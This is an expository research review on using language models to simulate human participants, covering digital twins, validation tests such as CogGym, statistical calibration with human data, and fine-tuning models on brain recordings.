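Fine-tuning helps when the training data include other people's answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues used Qwen3.5-27B, a much smaller model than Claude Opus 5.5. With a person's interview and survey in its prompt, it matched 69.0% of their answers. After fine-tuning on other participants' records and answers, it matched 75.2%, more than the prompted Claude twins did. Fine-tuning on demographics alone gave only 62.2%, so the improvement depended on the personal records. In the economic games, fine-tuning lowered the average error to 0.24, but only by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

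Fine-tuning has so far done little good on new questions, and sometimes harm. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on participants' answers in Twin-2K-500 and tested it on the mega-study. The spread of its answers rose from 63% to 93% of the human spread, but according to Ahn and colleagues, the question-specific variation it recovered fell from 4.31 percentage points to 1.71. The twins differed from each other more, but not in the ways that the real people did. Peng and colleagues also tried using Centaur to build their twins, and it did worse than GPT-4.1, perhaps because it is built on an older and weaker model.

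A much larger training set did not solve the problem. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a model fine-tuned on 2.9 million answers from 400,491 people in 210 social science experiments. Ahn and colleagues tested two versions. The version that did better on new experiments explained 3.65% of individual variation in experiments it had trained on, but only 1.83% in the new ones. GPT-4o-mini, without this training, explained 1.77% in the same new experiments.

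Gu and colleagues found a similar pattern for individual researchers. They fine-tuned a small Qwen model separately for each researcher, and it scored 3.50 for starting from the right premises, within 0.01 of its score with prompting. Fine-tuning one model on all the researchers together made its wording more like theirs but lowered the score to 2.71. A prompt that explained how to look for a person's habits of thought raised the score to 4.01.

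Better prompts have brought only small gains in predicting survey answers. In *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins*, Ye, Deng and Candogan (2026) had a model reorganise each person's record by background, decision-making and values. For 100 people from Twin-2K-500, this raised accuracy on withheld answers by about 1.2 percentage points compared with using the raw record.

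## How should a simulation be checked against human data?

Centaur and the digital twins did well on some tests and badly on others, so saying that a model matches human data means little unless you say which test it passed. The usual tests can be ranked roughly from least to most strict, and each can expose an error that the previous one misses.

### Six kinds of test

The least demanding test uses new participants in an experiment from the training data. A model that has only memorised the training participants' answers will do badly on it. But the new participants read the same text as the old ones, so a model can still pass by responding to familiar phrases regardless of their meaning.

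Changing the wording exposes this. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short moral scenarios from earlier studies and changed their meaning by altering a few words, sometimes a single letter. People and several language models rated both versions. These examples use GPT-4o-mini, and a negative rating means the act is immoral.

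| Original and altered act | People | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Blocking a wife from leaving home / from leaving Earth | −3.00 / −0.06 | −3.98 / −3.67 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour / an elderly mosquito | −2.36 / 1.22 | −3.47 / −3.28 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers / notes about the exam | −2.24 / −1.27 | −3.80 / −2.37 |

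The model's ratings barely changed in the first three cases, but in the last they changed more than people's did. An earlier study found a correlation of 0.95 between human and GPT-3.5 ratings of 464 unaltered scenarios. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer models may do better, but Schröder and colleagues also found notable discrepancies for Centaur.

A model may pass a test on a reworded scenario only because it has learned how people approach that particular task. Testing it on new tasks reveals this. Free-running generation, in which the model continues from its own earlier choices, reveals mistakes that step-by-step prediction from a person's actual choices misses. For example, it showed that Centaur failed to adapt when the rewards swapped.

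A model that runs alone may still get only the average right. If half the participants answer 20 and half answer 80, a model that always answers 50 has a perfect average and resembles nobody. Comparing the whole spread of answers catches this. The comparison should include how answers go together, because each answer can have a realistic spread by itself while the combinations are wrong. (Very rare behaviour, such as a harmful act that occurs once in 10,000 decisions, needs separate tests, because an ordinary sample will usually contain none.)

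In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) found wrong combinations of this kind. Human participants and five models read about a physician who discovered fraudulent billing and either kept silent or reported it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. They then rated the physician's motives and moral character. People who suspected the physician of wanting to harm a colleague tended to rate his character lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models than in people.

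The last test is whether a model's answers change as people's do when an experimenter intervenes. A model could reproduce the full spread of people's answers to one version of a question and still respond wrongly when the question changes. In the same study, reporting the fraud raised the physician's character ratings among people and in every model, but comparing only those ratings would have missed two differences. Reporting barely changed people's ratings of his desire to help others (−0.01 on a six-point scale) but raised the models' ratings by 0.65 to 3.52 points. It also led people to see more hostility in him (+0.66), while the models showed small or inconsistent changes.

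Models nevertheless predict the effects of many interventions well. In *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) collected 70 survey experiments with 469 effects and 119,330 American participants. They had GPT-4 simulate how representative samples of Americans would answer after seeing each version of the material, and used the difference in answers between versions as the predicted effect. The study's working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues' *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reports a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects, at least as good as that of human forecasters.

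The predicted effects were systematically too large, which a correlation can't show. If the true effects are 1, 2 and 3 and the predictions are 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Simulations also produce effects that people don't show. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 156 experiments in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also gave significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. With rates like these, a significant effect in simulated data is very weak evidence that the effect is real.

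The order of severity is only approximate, because GPT-4 ranked the effects of interventions well even though language models often fail the supposedly easier test of reproducing the spread of answers. A model that passes one test still has to be checked on the others, and the most relevant test is the one closest to the intended use.

### When the answers are in the training text

All of these tests can mislead if the experiment was published before developers collected the model's training text. The text may include the questions, the results and discussion of them, so the model can reproduce a finding without simulating anyone. This is called contamination, and it probably explains why the mega-study's twins showed the default effect only in a famous experiment.

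Questionnaires are especially vulnerable to data contamination. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and four widely used psychological questionnaires. The models could recall the items accurately, apply the scoring rules, and adjust their answers to reach a requested score. A human-looking personality profile from such a model may reflect only familiarity with the test.

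Researchers can search the training text if the developer has released it, but few developers of leading models have. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025), a guide to using models for rating words, also suggests testing for memorised passages, using obscure data, or using data published after the model's stated cut-off date, though outsiders can't verify that date. Researchers can also alter the experiment. After the change from "shame" to "shave", a model that relies on memory will give the remembered answer, which is now wrong.

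Testing a model on experiments that were unpublished at its training cut-off is the cleanest guard against it recalling the results. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that correlations stayed high for studies that were not public by GPT-4's cut-off date. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave several models without web access the plans that economists had registered before their results were known. She compared the models' forecasts with results first released after each model's cut-off.

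The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a method that always predicted the average effect in the other papers. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for that method and 0.040 for always predicting no effect. Contamination can't easily explain the model's greater accuracy. However, Vivalt asked the models to forecast the effects directly, without simulating participants. The result shows that a model can predict much about how people respond to interventions, but a simulated participant built on the same model might not respond as people do.

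### CogGym

Results from separate studies are hard to compare because each team writes its own prompts and chooses its own models. In September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues released *COGGYM*, which puts 258 experiments from 100 published papers into one system, with contributions from more than 30 laboratories. Most of the experiments concern everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for a bad outcome or what another person knows.

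The team first converts each experiment into a shared file format that holds the instructions, trials, possible answers and original human data. An AI agent drafts the file. A researcher then compares it side by side with the original experiment and requests corrections until the two match, which takes about an hour per experiment. The software generates a web page for human participants and a prompt for models from this file, so people and models get the same trials. Each of 50 models answered every trial ten times.

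The main score is R², the squared correlation between the average human answers and the average model answers. To see how reliable the human averages are, Wu and colleagues repeatedly split the original participants into two random halves and correlated the halves' averages. Half a sample is noisier than the whole, so they applied a standard correction that turns a correlation of r into 2r/(1 + r). For example, a correlation of 0.93 between the halves becomes 0.96, and squaring that gives an R² of 0.93.

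They also reran 15 randomly chosen experiments with 521 new participants. The new averages matched the original ones with a mean R² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noisy data and conversion errors therefore can't account for most of the model's shortfall, although Gemini came closer to the original averages than the new participants did in three of the 15 experiments. The procedure calls for excluding any experiment that proves unreliable, but so far they have rerun only these 15.

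The table gives the best score by any model. The second measure is the distance between the model's spread of answers and the human spread, where 0 is a perfect match.

| Measure | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| R², best model | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| R², human halves | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| R², random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Distance, best model | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Distance, human halves | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
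| Distance, random answers | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The video score is probably too high. The human figure comes only from experiments with enough individual data, and the best model's R² on the 62 video experiments that met this requirement was 0.23.

The distances also make the models look like better simulators than they are, because Wu and colleagues asked each model to estimate how a group of people would answer. When they used Gemini's ten separate answers instead, its median distance on text rose from 0.11 to 0.29, about as bad as random answering. Ten answers are too few to show the full spread, but the models' own answers did vary less than people's. GPT-5.2 had 72% of the human variability, Gemini 38% and Claude Opus 10%. A model can therefore estimate the spread of human answers fairly well but fail to reproduce it when answering as individual participants.

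In one experiment, for example, people saw the numbers 15, 39 and 35 from an unknown program and judged whether 41 was likely to come next. Only 2 of the 11 participants thought so, but three leading models output "yes" in every run because all the numbers are odd. The participants seem to have hedged between the odd-number rule and the possibility that the program favours numbers in the teens and thirties.

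Larger models matched people better, but among models with public parameters, newer ones were not clearly better on text after controlling for size. GPT-4o scored 0.52 on text and the later GPT-5.2 scored 0.51. The models don't seem to fall short of a full match because they are more accurate than people. On the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people were right 79% of the time and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance.

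Centaur scored 0.42 on text in CogGym, while a version of Llama 3.1 70B without the training on psychology experiments scored 0.48. Each score has a standard error of 0.03, so Centaur may not be worse, but it didn't show the advantage that Binz and colleagues found on their own new tasks. One possible reason is that CogGym requires answers in a format that differs from Centaur's training data and suits models trained to follow instructions.

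Some models may have scored better because their training data included the source papers. Given only the experimental materials, Gemini produced the exact title of the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments. Its scores were not significantly related to how closely its guesses matched the titles (r = 0.11). This is only mildly reassuring, because a model could have learned a result without being able to name the paper.

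CogGym covers only part of the order of severity. It doesn't yet support tasks where a participant's choices affect what happens next, so it can't be used to test free-running behaviour in games like the reversal task. R² is also a squared correlation, so it ignores errors of level and scale.

### Correcting simulated answers with human ones

After seeing such scores, a researcher still has to decide whether the model is close enough to use. In what Hullman and colleagues call heuristic validation, researchers show that simulated and human answers resemble each other in one setting, then rely on simulated answers alone in a related one. In statistical calibration, researchers ask some real people the question under study, measure the model's error on those people, and correct for it. This method doesn't assume that simulated answers resemble human ones.

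A simulation can closely resemble human data and still give wrong estimates if its small errors are correlated with the variable being studied. Suppose simulated donations are $5 too high for supporters of one party and $5 too low for supporters of the other. With equal numbers of each, the average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the parties is off by $10. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly, yet a regression on its labels was so biased that its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

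A simple case shows how the correction works. A researcher simulates 10,000 people answering a yes-or-no question, and the share answering yes is 0.62. She also puts the question to a random sample of 200 of the real people. Their share is 0.05 lower than the share among their own simulated counterparts, so

corrected estimate = 0.62 − 0.05 = 0.57

The correction is itself an estimate, so it adds uncertainty. If "gap" means a person's simulated answer minus their real one, then roughly

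standard error = √(variance of the gaps / 200 + variance of the simulated answers / 10,000)

The second term is tiny, and more simulation can shrink it further. The first term depends on how many people answered and how much the gaps vary. A constant gap would add no error, because the correction would remove it exactly.

If the simulation gives the right answer for 84% of individuals, the 95% margin of error is about 0.056, giving a range from 0.51 to 0.63. The 200 human answers alone would have a margin of 0.069, so adding the simulation gives the same precision as about 300 human answers. If the simulation is right for only 70% of individuals, the margin grows to 0.076, and the researcher would do better to use the human answers alone.

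A method called prediction-powered inference avoids this loss by deciding how much weight to give the simulation:

estimate = human average − λ × (simulated average for the 200 − simulated average for everyone)

Suppose the 200 people average 0.55 and their simulated counterparts average 0.60. The estimate is 0.55 − (0.60 − 0.62) = 0.57 with λ = 1, as before, and 0.55, the human average, with λ = 0. Researchers choose the λ that gives the least uncertainty, so with a large enough sample the estimate is at least as precise as one from the human data alone. For the simulation that is right 70% of the time, the best λ makes the estimate from 200 people about as precise as one from 230 people without a simulation.

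Gains in practice have been about that size. In a study that Hullman and colleagues describe, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave at most the precision of 11,275 human decisions. Another team, using 100 human answers in two large surveys, gained up to 14%.

The correction fails if the 200 people don't represent everyone else. If they are all students and the model's error is different for pensioners, subtracting 0.05 will be wrong for the whole population. It also fails if the model was trained on those 200 people's answers, because the model's error will then look smaller for them than it is for other people. A single average correction also can't fix comparisons between groups. The model might be 0.15 too high for one half of the population and 0.05 too low for the other. The corrected overall average would still be right, but the difference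 between the halves would be off by 0.20 unless the researcher corrected each half separately.

Calibration of this kind also requires some people to have answered the question. *SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for questions that no real person has answered. It needs digital twins of a group of people and the real people's answers to other questions. In one version, the researchers use the twins' answers to learn how the new question relates to the old ones, then apply that relationship to the real people's answers. If twins who like two films also tend to like a third, the method predicts that people who like the first two will like the third, whatever their own twins answered.

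Fan and colleagues tried this on film ratings by 500 people, treating each of 250 films in turn as one that nobody had rated. The twins' own predictions had an average correlation of 0.349 with the real ratings. Giving the language model each person's other ratings in the prompt raised the average correlation to 0.406, and the best version of SYN-DIGITS reached 0.516. On Twin-2K-500, the best method improved correlations by 11% to 417%, depending on how the researchers built the twins.

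The method can work even when twins are poor copies of individuals, as long as the relationships between questions are the same in twins and people. These relationships can differ. In the whistleblower study, suspected hostility was linked to a lower character rating in people, but much less so in most of the models. A researcher can't measure the remaining error without any human answers to the new question.

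### Replacing human participants

The strongest argument against replacing human participants with models would apply even to a model that had matched people in every past experiment. Using that model in place of people in a new experiment assumes that the match will continue. Past matches can't establish this, because equivalent outputs don't imply equivalent processes, a distinction that *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* also makes. The only direct check is to run the new experiment on people. Schröder and colleagues cite other critics who conclude from this that researchers might as well use the human data to begin with.

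They also cite a mathematical proof that no feasible procedure can find, from observations alone, a model that responds as people do to every possible input. This matters less in practice, since nobody needs a simulation to cover every possible input. But researchers usually run an experiment because existing evidence doesn't settle the answer, and a model trained on existing evidence deserves the least trust in those cases.

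Many uses of a simulation don't require a close match to human data. In *Executable Human Study Programs with Silicon Participants*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) argue that the resemblance needed depends on the claim being made. Their software turns a published study into a program that can be run with simulated participants. Running it can reveal a missing instruction or a fault in the analysis code even if the answers are nothing like a person's.

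Choosing which of several designs to try on people requires more fidelity, because the simulation has to rank them roughly correctly. Hullman and colleagues warn that effects in social science are often so small that a slight bias would produce many false leads. In one set of simulated experiments they describe, the model got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two it got wrong were among the smaller ones. When a decision will never be tested on people, the simulation should be compared with the guess that would otherwise be made, and Vivalt's forecasts beat simple guesses.

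None of this justifies replacing real people with simulated ones when the aim is to establish how real people behave, and Liu and colleagues explicitly reject that use. But a researcher who has human data can still benefit from a simulation, contrary to what the critics conclude, because calibration can help get more information from the same human sample. The published gains of 13% or 14% are too small to justify ending recruitment.

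## What does training on brain recordings add?

Behavioural tests can't fully establish that a model works as a person does. Brain recordings might help, because they partly capture how a person arrived at an answer. A model trained on both the recordings and the answers might learn more of the human process, and so behave more like a person in situations that the behavioural data don't cover.

### Brain activity as extra supervision

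In *WBE and DRL* (2018), the writer Gwern Branwen described training an ordinary neural network with brain activity as side data, meaning extra information about each training example. He credited the idea to a Reddit commenter called starspawn0, and argued that people who discussed artificial brains usually considered only two other options, training a network from scratch or scanning a particular brain and reproducing it neuron by neuron. A network that learns to classify images normally receives one label per picture. It could also receive a recording of somebody's brain activity while they looked at the picture, and training would push its internal activity towards the recording. In a simpler case, a record of drivers' eye movements shows which parts of a scene matter, so the network doesn't have to learn that on its own.

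Branwen hoped to use recordings from many people to find the general algorithm that each brain implements a little differently, rather than to copy anyone in particular. He thought this might produce human-level AI long before anyone could emulate a whole brain. He also suspected that for most tasks a simpler method with more ordinary data would work better. Before seeing the early prototypes, he would have expected EEG signals to convey nothing about music or images that a network couldn't learn more easily by itself.

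In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) propose training on brain recordings as a way to make AI safer. A model trained to copy behaviour can learn shortcuts that make it fail badly outside its training data. One remedy is process supervision, which trains a model on the right intermediate steps as well as the right answer. People can write down the steps of a mathematical solution but not those of avoiding a car accident or sensing what someone else feels, and brain recordings might fill that gap. Recordings might also help where behaviour hides malice or deceit, since a convincing lie and an honest answer can look identical in writing even if the brain activity behind them differs.

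Mineault and colleagues would copy only useful human features, such as robust perception and the capacity to cooperate, and leave out tendencies such as waging war and favouring one's own group.

Mineault and colleagues' main practical worry is that behaviour is much cheaper to record than brain activity. They cite one estimate that speech conveys about 39 bits of information per second, and another that a wide range of human behaviour is limited to about 10. In the brain-reading studies they surveyed, the best rate was 13.3 bits per second from electrodes implanted in the brain and about 7 from fMRI. But fMRI needs a dedicated room, technicians and coolant for the magnet. Brain data are therefore worth collecting only if they contain something that behaviour doesn't reveal, or if they become cheaper per bit. As of late 2024, they had seen no clear demonstration that fine-tuning on brain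 data improved a model in a way directly relevant to safety.

### How brain-tuning works

Much of the recent work concerns speech models. *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (Moussa and Toneva, 2025) uses fMRI recordings of people listening to autobiographical stories, with one brain image taken every two seconds. It starts from two existing models with 90 million parameters each, both trained on 960 hours of audio to fill in missing segments.

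The researchers cut the stories into two-second snippets and attached the preceding eight seconds to each, because blood flow takes several seconds to respond to neural activity. A training example is therefore a ten-second clip paired with one brain image. The speech model processes the clip, and the software averages its internal states. A readout, which is a layer of adjustable weights, turns this average into a predicted response at about 30,000 points in the hearing and language regions. Training then tries to minimise

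error = (1/B) × the sum over the B clips in a batch of (recorded response − predicted response)²

with the squared differences added up over all the points. The training algorithm works backwards from this error, through the readout and into the speech model, and adjusts both so that the next prediction will be closer. As with Centaur, the changes to the model were limited to low-rank adapters, here with 0.625% as many parameters as the model itself.

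People's brains differ in size and shape, so Moussa and Toneva mapped every brain onto a common surface, which let them use the same readout for everybody. For each batch of clips, they updated the model on one listener's responses at a time. This worked better than averaging responses across listeners first, possibly because averaging loses information specific to each listener.

### Predicting new people

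Moussa and Toneva brain-tuned the model on recordings from three people, about 16 hours each. They then froze the model and scored it in the usual way, by fitting a new regression for each person and correlating its predictions with recordings not used in the fitting. They adjusted this score for the noise ceiling.

Brain-tuning raised this score by up to 50% in relative terms, equivalent to a rise from 0.30 to 0.45. It also reduced the data needed from people whose recordings weren't used in tuning. For them, a model tuned on three listeners needed only about a fifth of the data to match the original model's best score, and a model tuned on one listener needed roughly twice that. However, the three-listener model was tuned on three times as many recordings of the same stories, so its advantage may come as much from the amount of data as from the variety of brains.

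The improvement carried over to another dataset, in which 16 different people listened to a 56-minute fictional story. The model tuned on the autobiographical stories did nearly as well there as one tuned on recordings from those 16 people. Prediction got slightly worse in the auditory cortex, perhaps because the language regions are larger and had more influence on the training.

Vaidya, Antonello and Huth (2026) also changed the recording method in *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG*. They tuned a speech model on fMRI from three people, froze it, and used it to predict recordings from nine patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. If the model had learned only the peculiarities of blood flow, tuning would not have improved its predictions of these much faster electrical recordings. The tuned model did better than the original,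 especially in the auditory cortex, but the gains were small. The power of its prediction errors, a measure of their squared size, fell by 1.16% for fluctuations slow enough for fMRI to follow and by 0.6% for faster ones. *RABBiT* (2026) also uses brain-tuning, to predict responses to speech in people with few recordings or none.

### Does a closer match improve language ability?

Brain-tuning trains a model to predict brain recordings, so gains on other tasks are more surprising than gains on that one. Moussa and Toneva found that their models improved at identifying the speech sounds in a clip and at classifying sentences by type. The sentence types come from a speech dataset that groups sentences by the range of sounds they contain. Neither task requires the model to understand what a sentence means, although Moussa and Toneva describe both as semantic.

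*When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026) trained language models to be worse at predicting brain activity. It used BERT, GPT-2 and a small Llama model, with fMRI recordings of people reading either a Harry Potter chapter or a set of stories. Each model continued to train on predicting text. At the same time, a readout learned to predict the reader's brain activity from the model's internal states, but the training algorithm reversed the sign of the readout's error before passing it back to the language model. This trained the readout to find brain-related information in those states and the model to keep less of it.

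A control model went through the same procedure, but with the brain images shuffled so that they no longer matched the text. Merlin and Toneva kept only the pairs of models in which the first had become significantly worse than the control at predicting brain activity but did not differ significantly from it at predicting text. They then tested both models in each pair on more than 200 datasets covering syntax, word meaning, reasoning and other aspects of language. One task is to tell "the cucumber was hurled" from "the cucumber were hurled".

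Overall, the models that had lost information about the brain did worse than the controls. The difference was significant for BERT and Llama. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on the Harry Potter recordings (p = 0.055) and was inconsistent on the recordings of other stories, where the procedure had removed less of this information. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a match with the brain is necessary for linguistic competence.

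The experiment is good evidence that brains and language models share useful information about language, but it doesn't show that the recordings contain any such information that the models lack. Brain activity during reading depends partly on grammar and meaning, so removing whatever helps a model predict that activity also removes some of its information about grammar and meaning, which lowers its scores on language tests. The scores would probably also fall if the readout predicted a linguist's annotations of the text instead of brain activity.

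Tuning the models towards the recordings is more relevant to that question. Merlin and Toneva did this too, and the tuned models beat the controls in every combination of model and dataset. They also did better than the original, untuned models in most combinations, but worse in some. This second comparison matters more to anyone deciding whether to pay for brain recordings.

### A brain as a teacher for decisions

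Speech and reading tell a model little about how people choose. Aquino, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Brain2Model Transfer*, used neural activity to help train a network on a decision task. Six epilepsy patients with implanted electrodes played a memory game in which they had to accept a target image and reject all others. Once they had accepted the target, a second image became the target, and the two kept alternating. The team recorded 371 neurons over 17 sessions and compressed each session's activity into seven numbers per moment. A small network then learned the same game by minimising

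total error = (1 − α) × error on the task + α × mismatch with the brain activity

where α sets how much the brain data count. With α at 0.02, the network made the right decision 98.7% of the time, compared with 96.7% when α was 0. That cuts the mistakes from 3.3% to 1.3%. The game is very simple, though, and a programmer could write its rules in a few lines. The team also tried ten values of α above 0 and picked out the one that did best, which somewhat flatters the result.

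Their other experiment used EEG from nine people who drove a car in virtual reality. The network had to compress and reconstruct pictures of driving scenes. Its average error was 0.080 without the EEG and 0.071 with it, at the best setting. But the EEG came with 133,120 video frames from the drives, while the network's ordinary training set had 12,000 images. Some of the improvement may come from the additional frames.

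### Information from the brain, or just more training?

A brain-tuned model might improve for reasons unrelated to what the recordings contain. The further training on the stories or images presented to participants could help by itself. The recordings may also act as a regulariser, meaning that they limit overfitting. An extra target that is hard to predict can do this even if it carries no useful information.

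Shuffling the recordings separates these explanations from a real contribution by the brain. The model still processes every clip, and the brain images are still real, but each clip goes with the wrong image. If further exposure or regularisation causes the improvement, it should survive the shuffling. If the improvement depends on how a brain responded to that particular clip, it should disappear. (Shuffling single images also destroys the smooth changes from one image to the next, so shifting the whole recording by a few minutes would be a better control.)

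Researchers have run several controls of this general kind:

| Control | Explanation it tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Further training on the audio, without recordings (Moussa and Toneva) | Exposure to the stories | No gain in predicting the brain |
| A language model's internal states in place of recordings (Moussa and Toneva) | Any rich description of the words would help | A smaller gain in predicting the brain, but an equal gain on the speech tasks |
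| Random numbers in place of recordings (Aquino and colleagues) | Regularisation by noise | Worse than real recordings on both tasks |
| Recordings in shuffled order (Merlin and Toneva) | Exposure and regularisation together | Models tuned on real recordings did better, but their training also differed in another way |

The audio control rules out the simplest explanation for the speech models. Together with the gains on electrode recordings from other people, it is fairly strong evidence that brain-tuning adds some information about brain activity to a model. Whether that information is useful for anything else is much less certain. On the speech tasks, Moussa and Toneva got the same benefit from the internal states of Llama 2, an ordinary language model, which can be collected without scanning anyone.

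Random numbers are a weak control because they lack the structure of real brain activity. Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that this structure might regularise the network and recommend testing with shuffled recordings. Their compression method also used the time within each trial as a guide, so the seven numbers may convey timing information that the network could have been given without brain recordings.

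The shuffled recordings in Merlin and Toneva's experiment are a good control for the models that lost information about the brain, because the two versions differed only in whether the recordings matched the text. They are not a clean control for the brain-tuned models, because training reversed the sign of the brain error for the control model but not for the brain-tuned one. A clean comparison would train a second model the same way as the brain-tuned model, but towards shuffled recordings.

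### Robustness and moral judgement

Some of the early hope for brain data came from computer vision. People still recognise a picture after small changes that make an image classifier fail, so researchers trained classifiers to match neural activity from animals as well as to name the object. Mineault and colleagues describe one study in which data from 8,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice raised a classifier's accuracy on noisy images by 22.5%. But most such studies compared their networks with ordinary ones, not with networks trained to be robust. The standard way to make a network robust is adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to fool the network.

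Mineault and colleagues followed this up with a simulation in which a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. They trained student networks on a simple classification task and tested them on altered inputs. With the smallest training set, a student that learned only from labels was right 45% of the time. One that also matched the robust network's internal activity reached 62%, and adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most about one percentage point. In a similar test on small photographs, the benefit of matching internal activity shrank as they added noise to that activity, and eventually vanished. This is discouraging because real recordings are noisy, so Mineault and colleagues suggest first fitting a neural model to the recordings and then training on the model's cleaner predictions.

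Moral judgement is closer to what people usually mean by safety. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned four language models on fMRI recordings of people who judged how immoral various acts were, and compared them with models fine-tuned only on written moral judgements. Adding the recordings did not improve the models' accuracy on a test of everyday moral judgement or their predictions of brain activity. For the largest model, the correlation with measured activity was 0.271 before any fine-tuning and 0.273 after training on both the judgements and the recordings.

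Brain-tuning failed to improve even the prediction of brain activity, so the experiment provides little evidence about how successful brain-tuning would affect moral judgement. The models were also small, with at most 864 million parameters. Mineault and colleagues suggest that there may have been too little data.

### The shortage of data

In the dataset with the 56-minute story, the scanner took an image every 1.5 seconds, or 2,400 an hour. The Harry Potter dataset has 1,211 images per reader, taken every two seconds over about 40 minutes of reading. Even the three people with the most recordings in Moussa and Toneva's study contributed only about 29,000 images each. Centaur's training data contain 10.7 million choices, and collecting one brain image for each at 2,400 an hour would take about 4,450 hours.

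Each image contains tens of thousands of measurements, which partly makes up for this. But nearby points in the brain tend to behave alike, and blood flow blurs together events that are several seconds apart. Vaidya and colleagues found that most of the usable signal in their recordings was in fluctuations that take ten seconds or longer. In principle, one image every five seconds, or 720 an hour, is enough to capture those. When they reduced their recordings to one image every four seconds, the tuned models predicted both fMRI and electrode data about as well as before. Scanning faster would therefore add little, so researchers need more hours of recording.

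Additional tuning data brings diminishing returns. In the same study, the improvement on electrode data grew with the logarithm of the number of stories used for tuning, so each doubling added about the same amount. If going from 5 hours to 10 brings a certain gain, a second gain of about that size takes another 10 hours, and a third takes another 20.

Mineault and colleagues recommend recording a few people for at least tens of hours each, and ideally hundreds, because short recordings are too noisy. One project has recorded people watching six seasons of the television series *Friends*, or about 50 hours. Pooling data across people also helps, as Moussa and Toneva found, but so far it has mainly improved predictions of brain activity.

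The content of the recordings is as much of a problem as the quantity. Most of the hours come from people who lay still while they listened, read or watched, rather than making decisions such as whether to lie or take a risk. Mineault and colleagues propose recording people for ten hours or more as they play games that involve cooperation, ethics or guessing what others think, such as *Diplomacy* and poker. In 2024 they knew of no attempt to fine-tune a model on brain recordings from games. Aquino and colleagues have since done so, but with a single-player memory game in which their six patients made only 6,800 decisions in total.

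## Can a model of the brain reproduce behaviour for the right reasons?

Brain-tuning changes an ordinary AI model, whereas builders of neural models try to reproduce the brain's own activity, and sometimes the behaviour it produces. No existing model reproduces both for everything an animal does. Some predict the activity of neurons but don't control anything. Others cover an entire human brain, but too coarsely to do what a brain does. Those that move a body represent small animals, and their most lifelike movements often come from components that have little to do with the animal's brain.

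### Predicting what neurons will do

A model of one part of the brain can be accurate without producing any behaviour. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes one example, a model of the fruit fly's motion vision by Lappalainen and colleagues. The model contains 64 types of visual neuron, connected as they are in the fly. The researchers set the parameters that the wiring doesn't determine by training the network on a visual task. The trained network could predict the activity of neurons across the fly's motion system. These predictions are better evidence of a shared mechanism than a regression fitted to the same neurons' recordings, because they came from the wiring and the task.

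In ZAPBench, a forecasting benchmark that Schons describes, models receive the past activity of over 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish and predict what those neurons will do next. This applies step-by-step prediction to neurons and has a similar weakness, because activity that changes slowly is easy to forecast from its own recent past. Zanichelli and colleagues want tests of brain models to cover behaviour in a body and responses to controlled interference, as well as predictions of activity.

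### Fitting a model to one person's scan

Researchers can't record most individual neurons in people, so they model whole brain regions. *Principles and Operation of Virtual Brain Twins* (2026) uses "virtual brain twin" to mean a personalised model that combines data on the structure and activity of someone's brain. Despite the similar name, such a model is very different from a digital twin that answers survey questions.

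Rubén Herzog and colleagues built personalised models of 6,986 people from 16 countries, according to The Brighter Side's *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*. Of these, 5,063 were healthy, and the rest had Alzheimer's disease, mild cognitive impairment or a form of frontotemporal degeneration. Each person had lain in an fMRI scanner without doing a task. The model divides the brain into 90 connected regions, each with one population of neurons that excites other neurons and one that inhibits them. The researchers adjusted the model's parameters until its simulated fMRI signal resembled the person's real one.

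They tested whether personalisation helped in 2,018 of the participants, divided into 34 groups. The personalised models fitted the recorded activity 12% better on average than models fitted to the group, and the fit improved for all but 19 people. Some improvement is expected, because a model with settings for each person has more freedom to match that person's scan, including its noise. A stricter test would fit the model to one scan and predict another. The researchers also compared the models with one measurement they had not used in the fitting, the volume of grey matter in each region. In over 90% of the 6,017 people with this measurement, regions with more grey matter tended to have higher values of the parameters for excitability. The average correlation was 0.266, so the parameters seem to reflect something real about the brain, but only loosely.

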